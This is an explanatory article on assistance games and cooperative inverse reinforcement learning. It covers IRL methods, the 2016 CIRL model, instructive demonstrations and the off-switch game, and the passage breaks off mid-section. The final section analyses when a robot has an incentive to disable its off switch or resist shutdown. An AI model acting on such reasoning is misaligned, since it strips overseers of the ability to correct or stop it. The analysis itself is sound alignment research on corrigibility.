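# Assistance games: learning what people want from one demonstrator or several

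## Learning a goal by watching a person, 1998 to 2015

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing what the person wants. The person and the machine act in the same surroundings, and the person's preferences determine the score of both. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn them from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the model, which is also called CIRL after the paper's title. Later researchers extended it to a machine that serves several people whose wishes may conflict. The model belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and it borrows from robotics, decision theory and the theory of voting.

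Most parts of the assistance game are older than 2016. They come from roughly fifteen years of work on robots and programs designed to infer the purpose of a task by watching someone do it.

### Planning with a known goal

Engineers usually describe a household robot's task, such as bringing its owner drinks, as a Markov decision process (MDP). Each state is a possible situation, described by where the robot is, whether the kettle is hot and what is in the mug. The actions are the things the robot can do, such as driving to the counter or gripping the mug. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action; a grip might succeed nine times in ten. A reward function assigns a number to each state, such as 1 when the owner receives a drink and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

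A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its expected return is the average total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a drink that arrives after five steps contributes about 0.59 and one after ten steps about 0.35, so the best policy delivers the drink quickly. Once an engineer has specified all the ingredients, standard algorithms compute a policy with the highest expected return.

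The reward is the hard part to specify. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Abbeel and Ng made a similar point about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Although Abbeel and Ng both knew how to drive, they did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

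An MDP also assumes that the robot sees the whole state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it does not, so it acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in and is revised as evidence arrives. For a household helper, the hidden part of the state is usually what the owner wants. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on home assistants, therefore splits the state into a world that both parties can see and a goal that the helper must infer. For example, the robot can see the kettle and the coffee press but has to infer which drink its owner wants.

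### From behaviour back to reward

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, posed the inference problem in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and finds behaviour. The person under observation is called the demonstrator.

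Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and ran straight into a difficulty that has never gone away: many rewards fit the same behaviour. The reason is easy to see from the condition for a policy to be optimal, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, derives in a few lines. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s onwards under the observed policy. If reward depends only on the state, then the reward for the present state is the same whatever the demonstrator does next, and it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is a requirement on the future:

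average V after the chosen action ≥ average V after any other action, in every state.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because both sides are then zero. Doubling a reward that passes, or adding the same constant to every state, produces another that passes. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among these rewards. Their method picks one that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by as wide a margin as possible, which linear programming can find efficiently. This rules out the zero reward, but the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't show that the reward with the widest margin is the right one.

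Even without trivial rewards such as zero, many rewards can explain the same behavior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a small example in which the expert's chosen action leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice. In principle, a robot can learn more from varied observations than from watching one person in one kitchen. The optimal policies for two different discount rates, or for two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

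### Matching the demonstrator's results

Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from demonstrations without resolving the ambiguity. They studied apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a policy from demonstrations and then acts without the demonstrator. For that purpose, it may not matter which of the candidate rewards is true.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a car, φ(s) might record whether it has just hit something and which lane it is in, and the unknown weights w express how much the driver cares about each. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature over time, and the policy's expected return is exactly w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's,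 its expected return is therefore within ε of the expert's for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know which weights are right.

The algorithm, known as feature matching, starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. For some set of probabilities, picking one of the collected policies at random at the start and following it throughout then gives feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

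"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on a simulated highway. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learned controllers reproduced every style. In the nasty case, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned driving. Both figures were practically zero in the nice case. The test was qualitative, because there was no specified true reward to score against and the researchers chose each final policy by inspection. In a separate grid-world test with a known reward, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions directly.

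The guarantee covers only the environment in which the demonstrations took place, and this limit matters for an assistant. Abbeel and Ng argued that a reward is the most "transferable" description of a task, because one can compute a new policy from it when circumstances change. But their algorithm does not promise to find the true reward. The reward it finds can match the true one in the kitchen where the demonstrations took place and still differ from it in a new kitchen.

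### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People also fall short of optimal behaviour, and a method that takes every action as the best available will draw wrong conclusions from a slip. Ramachandran and Amir replaced the assumption of perfection with a probability. Let θ be the reward parameter, the hidden quantity that fixes what the person wants, and let Q(s, a; θ) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator then chooses a with probability

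P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call such a demonstrator noisily rational. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose the owner wants either tea or coffee, and the robot initially gives each a 50 per cent chance. Reaching for the kettle is worth 1 to someone who wants tea and 0 to someone who wants coffee, and reaching for the coffee press has the opposite values. With β = 2, an owner who wants tea reaches for the kettle 88 per cent of the time. Seeing one reach for the kettle raises the robot's belief in tea from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second, independent reach raises it to 98. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each hypothesis by the probability of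 the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Ramachandran and Amir's method gives a probability for every candidate reward, whereas Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 gives a single answer. The older algorithm is a special case that returns the most probable reward when the expert is optimal, the policy is fully known, and the prior expects most states to matter little. In tests on random MDPs with imperfect demonstrators, the newer method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the policy that does best on average across the possible rewards is the optimal policy for the average reward, because the expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. This result applies to a robot that has finished learning, because the average reward leaves out the options of a robot that can still wait,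 watch or ask a question.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. Their starting point was a gap in feature matching: when a demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match the same features, and Abbeel and Ng offered no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths that matches the features and otherwise commits to as little as possible, which is what maximum entropy means. In a world without chance events it takes the form

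P(path | θ) = exp(θ·f) / Z,

where f counts the features along the path. Paths with equal reward get equal probability. The formula for single actions lacks that property. Imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The action-by-action model gives the lone route 50 per cent and the other two 25 each, while the path model gives each route a third.

The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action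 model is statistically significant but small, and predicting drivers better does not necessarily mean knowing better what they want. For example, a person who keeps opening the cupboard where the coffee used to be is highly predictable, but a robot that doesn't account for forgetting might conclude that she likes the cupboard. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) later gave exact mathematical conditions for the kinds of error in the assumed model of behaviour that IRL can tolerate.

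### The coffee and the lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in a simple way to build a helpful robot, which is to have it watch a person, infer the person's reward function, and act on it.

The robot should not adopt the person's reward as its own. If it learned from a person's behaviour that coffee is rewarding and adopted that reward, it would try to get coffee for itself. Instead, the robot should have the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward, and should treat what it learns as information about that reward. This also distinguishes the problem from the older principal-agent problem in economics, where a principal (the person on whose behalf someone acts, such as an employer) has to motivate an employee who has his own desires. A robot need not have desires of its own. If its designers could write down the correct reward, they could simply program it in, so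 the whole difficulty is that the robot does not know what the person's reward is.

The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the demonstrator is trying to complete the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare beans are, and show what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The learner might ask about the button with the steam symbol or have a go under supervision. All of this looks like wasted effort if the only hypothesis is that the person wants coffee fast. The noisy models do not help much, because they treat departures from efficiency as accidents, whereas a teacher's departures are deliberate and carry more information than the efficient route would.

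Cakmak and Lopes had come close to this in 2012. They let a teacher choose the situations from which an expert would demonstrate, to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward as fast as possible. But learning was the goal in itself, and the expert still behaved efficiently once the demonstration began.

### Helping while the goal is still hidden

Apprenticeship learning has a further limitation for household use, because the robot first watches and then works alone, while an assistant has to help as the person is doing the task. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models that situation as a hidden-goal MDP, a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part of the state. The model describes how the person behaves under each possible goal. The assistant uses the person's actions to update its belief about the goal, then chooses the help it expects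 to most reduce the total effort of reaching it. When the owner fills the kettle, for example, the robot can fetch the tea before anyone asks if it is confident enough to risk a wasted trip.

Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best assistive action is PSPACE-complete even in this restricted problem, and that it remains so when actions have no random effects. No efficient general algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems. But in one fairly common class of assistance problems, a simple short-sighted rule performs nearly optimally.

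The hidden-goal MDP already has a helper, a person with a private goal, and action under uncertainty, which is much of what the 2016 model needed. But it leaves out any choice by the person. Fern and colleagues built the person's policy into the model along with the environment, so the modeled person cannot choose to act differently because an assistant is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the human as a second decision-maker, which they called "crucial to modeling the human's incentive to *teach*". This also changes the belief update, because how much an action reveals depends on what the person would have done with other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still has its robot keep a Bayesian belief over candidate goals, and describes this dependence on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

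### Two people, one machine

All of these methods assume one reward function, even when several people supply the data. Ziebart and colleagues pooled the data from their 25 drivers and learned a single "collective utility function". Pooling is harmless if taxi drivers want roughly the same things from a route. Where people disagree, someone has to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Social choice theory studies such decisions.

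Some social choice methods use ordinal preferences, which rank the options, while others use cardinal preferences, which also give the strength of each preference as a number called a utility. Plurality voting counts only first choices and picks the option with the most. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, and with three options it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. A social welfare function combines people's utilities into one number to maximise. The two most common are the sum of the utilities and the minimum, which favours whoever is worst off.

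Suppose Ana and Ben share a house, and the robot sets the heating to cool, medium or warm.

| | Cool | Medium | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plurality votes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda points | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Medium is best by the sum and by the minimum, and it is nobody's favourite. Plurality gives it no votes at all, and the Borda count cannot separate the three settings. No cleverer way of counting the rankings would fix this. If medium were worth only 0.1 to each of them, Ana and Ben would submit exactly the same rankings, and medium would have the lowest total. (People may also misreport their preferences to get their way, the subject of a theorem by Allan Gibbard that later work on demonstrators took up.)

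A robot that watches people instead of asking them can also go wrong by treating them as one person. Ana, alone in the house, sets the heating to cool, and Ben sets it to warm. If both choose reliably, they rarely choose medium, and a robot that pools their choices and fits a single noisily rational demonstrator to them will rank medium as the least attractive setting. By the formula for single actions, this happens once β exceeds about 2.4. Below that, each of them chooses medium often enough that it no longer ranks last.

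Learning a separate reward for each person avoids the pooling mistake but brings back the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in 2000. If all of Ana's utilities are multiplied by ten, a perfectly rational Ana behaves exactly as before. So does a noisily rational Ana if β shrinks by the same factor, since only the product of β and utility enters the formula. But the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities now favours cool, by 6 to 4.4. The table puts the two on an equal footing by making each person's utilities add up to 1, a convention the robot could not have learned from their behaviour.

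## The assistance game of 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a formal definition of the "value alignment problem" for one person and one robot. They did not study households like Ana and Ben's, though they remarked that it would be interesting to study a robot serving a group of people with competing objectives.

### The rules of the game

An assistance game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with H for the human and R for the robot:

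- S is the set of world states, as in an MDP.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the chance of each next state, which depends on what both of them do.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions once θ is fixed.
- P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.
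- γ is the discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and θ from P₀. Only the person sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At every step both players see the current state, each picks an action, and each then sees what the other picked. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and T determines the next state. The robot does not see its reward, since it could otherwise use it to work out θ, so its policy may depend only on the states and actions so far.

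Both players also know P₀. A referee for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, found this assumption strange and suggested reading P₀ simply as the robot's prior belief (NIPS, 2016). That reading works, but the person still has to know the prior, because to teach well she must work out what the robot will conclude from her actions.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and an optimal pair has the highest expected return. The two players have the same reward, so a pair that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. The hidden-goal MDP is the special case in which θ specifies a goal and the person's policy is fixed in advance.

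### Why the person teaches and the robot learns

Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, since the definition doesn't reward either one separately. The person's action brings some reward immediately and also changes the robot's beliefs, which affect its later actions and the reward they bring. She therefore does best to accept a worse action now whenever the robot's better behaviour later makes up for the lost reward. Similarly, information about θ is valuable to the robot only as far as it leads to better actions, so asking about the button with the steam symbol is worthwhile if the question loses less reward than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

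In an assistance game, a person teaches the robot only as long as teaching helps her get what she wants. An owner who wants her coffee in the next two minutes and will never use the robot again has no reason to explain anything to it.

### One planner in place of two

Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than planning for a single robot. The general problem, in which several actors share a reward and each has observations that the others do not, is called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete with two or more actors. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exact methods for an ordinary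 POMDP over a fixed number of steps take exponential time. Much of the difficulty arises because each actor has to guess what the others have seen and what they think she has seen.

An assistance game is a much easier case. Only θ is private, the person learns it at the start, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took advantage of this with a method from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduced the method with a small example. Two controllers share one yes-or-no observation, each has a private one as well, and each must choose between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations a controller might see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The method adds an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared observation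 and gives each controller a prescription, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the private observation. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, and the coordinator can search them separately for each value of the shared observation. This takes 32 evaluations instead of 256, and the best plan is exactly as good as before.

In an assistance game, the coordinator sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and the person a decision rule from Θ to Aᴴ, such as "if you want tea, fill the kettle; if you want coffee, grind the beans". The person follows the rule according to her own θ. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ) and whose observation is the person's latest action, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets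 out. If she fills the kettle, the coordinator can rule out every θ for which the rule prescribed something else.

Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that every assistance game has such a POMDP, with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, and that the coordinator can match the return of any pair of policies. The players can carry out any of the coordinator's plans themselves, because both see everything it would see. A NIPS referee thought the proof was either wrong or unclear at this point, because the coordinator's output includes a decision rule for the person. The objection fails because the robot can compute the whole output and execute only its own half. Hadfield-Menell (2021) spells out this step in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

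The reduction also shows how much the robot has to remember. In any POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the current belief. Here the world state is visible, so the belief concerns θ alone, and the coordinator's belief is the same as the robot's. Some optimal pair of policies therefore uses only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself on the person's side. The state and belief together are a sufficient statistic for the history. After a year of mornings in the kitchen, the robot needs to remember only one probability distribution over what the owner wants. The person can track that distribution too, having seen everything the robot saw.

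In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state has to include every actor's private history, which keeps growing. The assistance game avoids this, which produces the exponential saving, but part of the difficulty moves to the coordinator's choice of action. At every step it chooses among |Aᴿ|·|Aᴴ|^|Θ| combinations of a robot action and a decision rule for the human. With four actions each and two possible values of θ, there are 4 × 4² = 64 combinations; with ten values, there are more than four million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the POMDP as useful mainly as a theoretical tool and a basis for practical approximations, because exact solutions are hard to find. Later algorithms avoid listing all the decision rules.

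### Paperclips and staples

The definition allows both players to act at every step, but the rest of the 2016 paper concerns a simpler arrangement that matches apprenticeship learning. In the learning phase the person and the robot take turns, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, later studied a variant in which both act at once and the robot announces its policy first. By choosing which doors in a maze to unlock, for instance, their robot can set up situations in which the person's route reveals where she wants to go.)

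The paper's worked example has one action in each phase. The person wants office supplies, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The person goes first and can make two items: (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), with paperclips listed first. The robot then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0), so it produces 100 items in a mixed batch but only 90 when they are all of one kind.

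Suppose first that the person ignores the robot and maximises the value of her own two items. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three choices are worth the same. If the robot knows this and sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5, a mixed batch is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ = 0.5 and makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50, whereas 90 of either item would be worth 45.

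Now suppose that θ is 0.49 and that the person knows how the robot will respond.

| Person makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.02 | (0, 90) | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | (50, 50) | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | (90, 0) | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The greedy choice is to make two staples, which is worth 0.02 more than making one of each. But the robot then makes 90 staples, although the person is nearly indifferent between the two items and would prefer the larger mixed batch. Making one of each instead loses 0.02 at the start and gains 4.10 afterwards.

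She should do this whenever θ is close enough to the middle. Through her first action she is really choosing among 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixture is worth 51 whatever θ is, so she is indifferent when

92(1 − θ) = 51, that is, θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The same calculation for paperclips, 92θ = 51, gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these two values she makes one of each. The robot now has to infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, and from one of each that θ lies in the middle band. But its best responses don't change. The average θ after two staples is about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best, and the average after one of each is still 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

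The gain is small on average. With every θ equally likely, the instructive pair produce a total worth about 69.27, compared with 69 for the greedy person and her robot. About 11 per cent of people fall in the middle band, and even there the gain never exceeds 5.

### Two theorems about apprenticeship

Theorem 2 concerns the deployment phase, when the robot can no longer learn anything. The robot never finds out θ exactly, but it doesn't need to, because its best policy is to act as though θ were the average of its belief. It applied this rule above when it treated "somewhere between 0 and 0.5" as 0.25. The proof extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards.

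Theorem 3 concerns the demonstrator. Call the greedy policy πᴱ, for "expert", and write br(π) for the best response to π, the strategy that does best against it. The robot's best response to an expert is ordinary IRL: infer θ on the assumption that the demonstration was efficient, then act on the average. The theorem states that there are games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

A person facing a robot that runs IRL may do better by breaking the assumption on which IRL rests, as the office supplies example proves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even if a robot built to expect efficient demonstrations would misread them.

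"There are games" is a modest claim, and a NIPS referee asked whether the office supplies game works only because the person and the robot have different abilities. It does, because if the robot could make only the person's three batches, she could choose greedily, the robot could copy her, and she would get the best possible outcome both times. She would then have no reason to teach. Copying can also be inadequate when the robot has the same abilities but has to start from somewhere else, as in the paper's experiment.

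### Computing an instructive demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved the office game by exhaustive search, which is infeasible for a robot moving around a building. They therefore developed an approximation that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, and that the robot learns by feature matching.

A person who wants such a robot to find her true θ should give it a demonstration whose feature totals are typical of someone with that θ. Let φ(τ) be the feature totals along a path τ, and let μ(θ) be the average totals that the robot expects from a demonstrator whose parameter is θ. The person picks the path that maximises

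φ(τ)·θ − η‖μ(θ) − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she collects along the way. The second penalizes a path whose features differ from what the robot expects of someone like her, and η sets how much she cares about being understood. When η = 0, she is the expert again. Ideally, the penalty would be the robot's regret, which is the reward it later loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true θ. Calculating the regret for every candidate path takes a lot of computation, so the penalty uses the squared distance between the features instead.

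A map with two attractive spots, one slightly better than the other, shows the difference between the two terms. The expert walks straight to the better spot and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is and little else. The instructive path visits both spots, because a robot that allows for noise expects a demonstrator who likes both to spend some time at each. The robot's estimate of the reward is then much more accurate. If it later starts work next to the lesser spot, it will have learned that the spot has some value.

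### The grid experiment

The paper tested this rule on a simulated grid. During the first half of the time steps, the person steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The features measured closeness to a few fixed points whose locations both players knew, and the weights in θ were drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot ran maximum entropy IRL, the method Ziebart and colleagues had used on taxi routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations on the same 500 random reward parameters, once with 3 features and once with 10.

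They used three measures, and lower is better on each. Regret was the main one. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, compared the paths that the inferred reward would predict with those that the true reward would predict. The last measure was the distance between the inferred and the true rewards themselves. The dissertation gives the results as numbers:

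| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.5 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. With 3 features, they removed nearly all of the regret. With 10 features, they cut it by almost three quarters, although the inferred rewards were hardly any closer to the true ones. A single path apparently conveys enough about ten numbers for the robot to act well, even though it cannot convey them accurately.

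A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the person to be, using a setting that works like β in the noisy-choice formula. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. At β = 0, the robot treats every path as random and learns nothing. At very high β, it expects only the single best path, and because a great many rewards share the same best path, the person can't show it which of them is hers. A robot that allows for some error can treat a detour to the second spot as evidence that she likes that spot, while a robot expecting perfection could not interpret the detour.

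The demonstrator was a program, and no people took part. The program knew θ and which algorithm the robot ran, and it optimised its demonstrations for that algorithm. Two of the four NIPS referees raised doubts about whether the model would work in practice, and one asked for experiments with real data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* gives another reason for doubt. A person who wants to teach a robot optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task, and on a complicated task she may find it easier just to do the job well.

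### When the two players have not agreed on a plan

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the optimal pair of policies is the best the person and the robot can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before she learns θ. The coordinator in the reduction effectively programs both of them, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality", though possibly helpful for training people to be better teachers. They left open how two independent players would arrive at policies that fit each other.

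In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell proved that two policies can be best responses to each other and still fall short of the optimum. In his example, the person has several equally good routes to demonstrate, and the robot must later decide whether to enter a kind of terrain that she never crossed. If she picks a route at random, her choice carries no information, so the robot ignores it and she has no reason to choose differently. Both would do better with a convention in which one route means "enter" and another means "keep out". The opposite convention would work equally well, but if she uses one and the robot uses the other, the robot will do the opposite of what she meant. A technical note, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, gives conditions under which the players at least approach an equilibrium, but describes those conditions as "arguably very strong".

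A robot can draw the wrong conclusion if it misjudges whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that is learning whether it may walk on the grass. A "literal" person who is allowed on the grass is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A teaching person who is allowed on the grass always takes it, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it will often be wrong if the person is actually literal.

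Milli and Dragan showed that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot's best response to her. Let H₁ be a person who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the best response to H₁. Writing U for the shared payoff, they proved that in every game with a common payoff

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first and last hold because R₀ is a best response to H₀ and R₁ is a best response to H₁, and the middle one holds because H₁ improves on H₀. The worst pairing is a robot that expects the person to teach and a person who doesn't. In the office game this mismatch makes no difference, because R₀ and R₁ give the same answers.

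Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person crossed a grid in which three colours of tile could each be safe or dangerous, which makes eight possible rewards. Half of them earned money only for their own moves. The other half knew that a second person would watch them, learn from them and earn them a bonus. As the theory predicts, a robot that expected teaching did worse with the first group than a literal robot did with the second. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. This happened even though its model of teaching, which came from cognitive science, had been fitted to the same data. Milli and Dragan suspected that people differ in how much they teach and found some evidence that they do, but letting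 the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help.

The argument that the person should teach holds up better than the argument that the robot should assume she will. In the dissertation's simulated cooking game, a robot helps to prepare one of four recipes without knowing which. Hadfield-Menell tested different kinds of simulated person with robots trained to expect different kinds. When the person taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she made random errors. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40 per cent if she was not. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots because a person can teach more easily if she can predict how the robot will interpret her actions.

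## The off-switch game and its critics, 2016 to 2025

A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether the robot still has this reason when it is unsure what its owner wants. Its model is an assistance game in which the robot makes one decision and the person at most one.

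Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to make a robot corrigible by adjusting its utility function so that it lost nothing by being switched off. At best, this left the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

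### Act, switch off or ask

Suppose the robot plans to clear out the fridge. Let U be the value of the plan to the owner, which is negative if the plan would do harm. The owner knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

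A rational owner allows the plan exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). If the robot decides alone, it can get the average value E[U] by acting or 0 by switching off, whichever is larger. The value of deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0. The formula can also be written as the smaller of two quantities:

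Δ = min{ P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0] }.

The first quantity is the harm the owner prevents that a robot that always acts would cause. The second is the benefit she allows that a robot that always switches itself off would forgo. Δ is therefore zero only if the robot is sure that the plan does no harm or sure that it does no good. If it has any doubt about the sign of U, deferring is strictly better, even when it is 99 per cent confident that the owner would approve.

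For example, let U be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.5. The plan is good with probability 0.6, and a good plan is worth 0.75 on average. It is bad with probability 0.4, and a bad plan is worth −0.5 on average. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 because the owner stops every bad plan, so Δ is 0.20.

The result depends on the owner's choice carrying information about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 0.25, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has the same incentive if it models its owner as an ordinary part of the environment, because it treats her decision as a random event unrelated to the plan's quality.

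### Owners who make mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability ε. She blocks some good plans and lets some bad ones through, so deferring is worth

0.45(1 − ε) − 0.20ε = 0.45 − 0.65ε.

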